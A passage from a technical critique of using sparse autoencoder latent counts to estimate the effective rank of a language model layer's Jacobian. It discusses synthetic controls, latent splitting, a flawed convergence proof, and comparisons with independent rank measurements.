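The last control used synthetic data with 500 features in 64 dimensions, where only 50 of the features affected the output. In all 24 runs, the method recovered none of those 50 features' directions, even when a cosine of 0.3 was enough for a match. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine above 0.3 about 0.8% of the time, so a few dozen random latents should have matched some of the 50 by chance. The zero recall may therefore indicate a fault in the test as well as a weakness of the method.

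The scores did better on a known circuit of 56 latents that Pythia-70M uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. On sentences that involve agreement, the top 5% of latents by score included 55 of the 56. On general text, recall fell to 4%. The scores can identify latents that matter for a task, but a count on general text may miss latents for tasks that are rare in that text.

### Why the latent count doesn't estimate the rank

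Suppose the output depends on only one direction in a layer, so κ is 1, and an SAE has one latent for it with a score of 1. A larger SAE splits this latent into 100, each active on different inputs and with a score of 0.01. The count then falls from 1 to 0 if the threshold is 0.02, or rises to 100 if it is 0.005. κ is still 1 because the network hasn't changed.

The threshold can also produce a plateau in the count. If the scores of all latents add up to 1, at most 200 of them can reach 0.005, however large the dictionary is. A count that levels off at 200 would then reflect the total score and the threshold, regardless of the layer's rank.

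Sarkar and Deka offer a proof that the count converges to the number of eigenvalues of $\Sigma_J$ above some cutoff. It assumes, among other things, that the decoder directions eventually span every direction that affects the output. But the proof allows only one latent per direction, which contradicts their own explanation of the 28,801 latents, that several can share a direction. They also claim that the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff can't exceed the effective rank, κ. This is false when the eigenvalues are in the ratio 2:1:1:0 and the cutoff is low, because three eigenvalues are above the cutoff and the effective rank is 2.83.

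They also computed the participation ratio of the latents' scores, which needs no threshold and stayed near 280 at every dictionary size. This suggests a few hundred latents dominate the measured effects. The ratio is not a lower bound on κ, because it is computed from the latents' scores rather than the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_J$. Like any order-2 count, it would barely change if the number of weak latents grew.

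### Independent measurements

Other researchers have also found that many active latents have little effect. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranks latents by combining their activations with output gradients. Masking the lowest-ranked latents hardly reduced performance, and the paper concludes that the vast majority of latents don't influence the output. This supports the claim that fewer latents affect the output than fire, but not the limit of 1,990.

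The closest independent measurement of rank is much lower. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for each layer of three language models and multiplied them together. They then used the same entropy formula to calculate the effective rank of the map from the first layer's input to the final residual stream.

| Model | Width | Effective rank |
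|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | about 42 |
| OLMo 3 7B before training | 4,096 | about 326 |

The effective rank was about 436, or 11% of the width, even for the last layer of Llama alone. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also reports that a small number of directions account for most of the average effect on later layers.

These results don't directly refute a κ near the layer width in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Fernando and Guitchounts started from the first layer, gave each layer a single token without context, and kept at most 512 directions when multiplying the Jacobians. They also averaged the Jacobians before squaring them, whereas κ is computed by squaring them first. In the example with output $x_1x_2$, the average Jacobian is zero even though κ is 2. Conversely, Ostrow and colleagues show that the average can have a completely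 flat spectrum even when the individual Jacobians' spectra fall steeply, if the strongest direction differs between inputs.

Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the low effective rank they found as an upper limit on the number of independent features that can pass from the input to the output. The pentagon is a counterexample because its five features affect the output through two dimensions.

Directions chosen by their effect on the output can outnumber the layer's dimensions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses the average Jacobian to find, for each vocabulary token, a direction in which changing the activations makes the model more likely to produce that token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the layer has dimensions, so these directions overlap. Only a relatively small number are strongly active at once. The vocabulary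 size determines the total number of directions, so that total does not estimate how many features the layer has. The paper finds that most of the model's features lie outside this set.

The effects of single latents don't add up to a count when other latents can produce the same effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies GPT-2 on sentences where it must choose between two names. Switching off a latent for the correct name reduced that name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits, but with 15 such latents switched off together, the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids ablation because other latents may carry the same information. If two latents are exact copies and either is enough to produce the output, removing each one alone gives a count of zero, although removing both changes the output.
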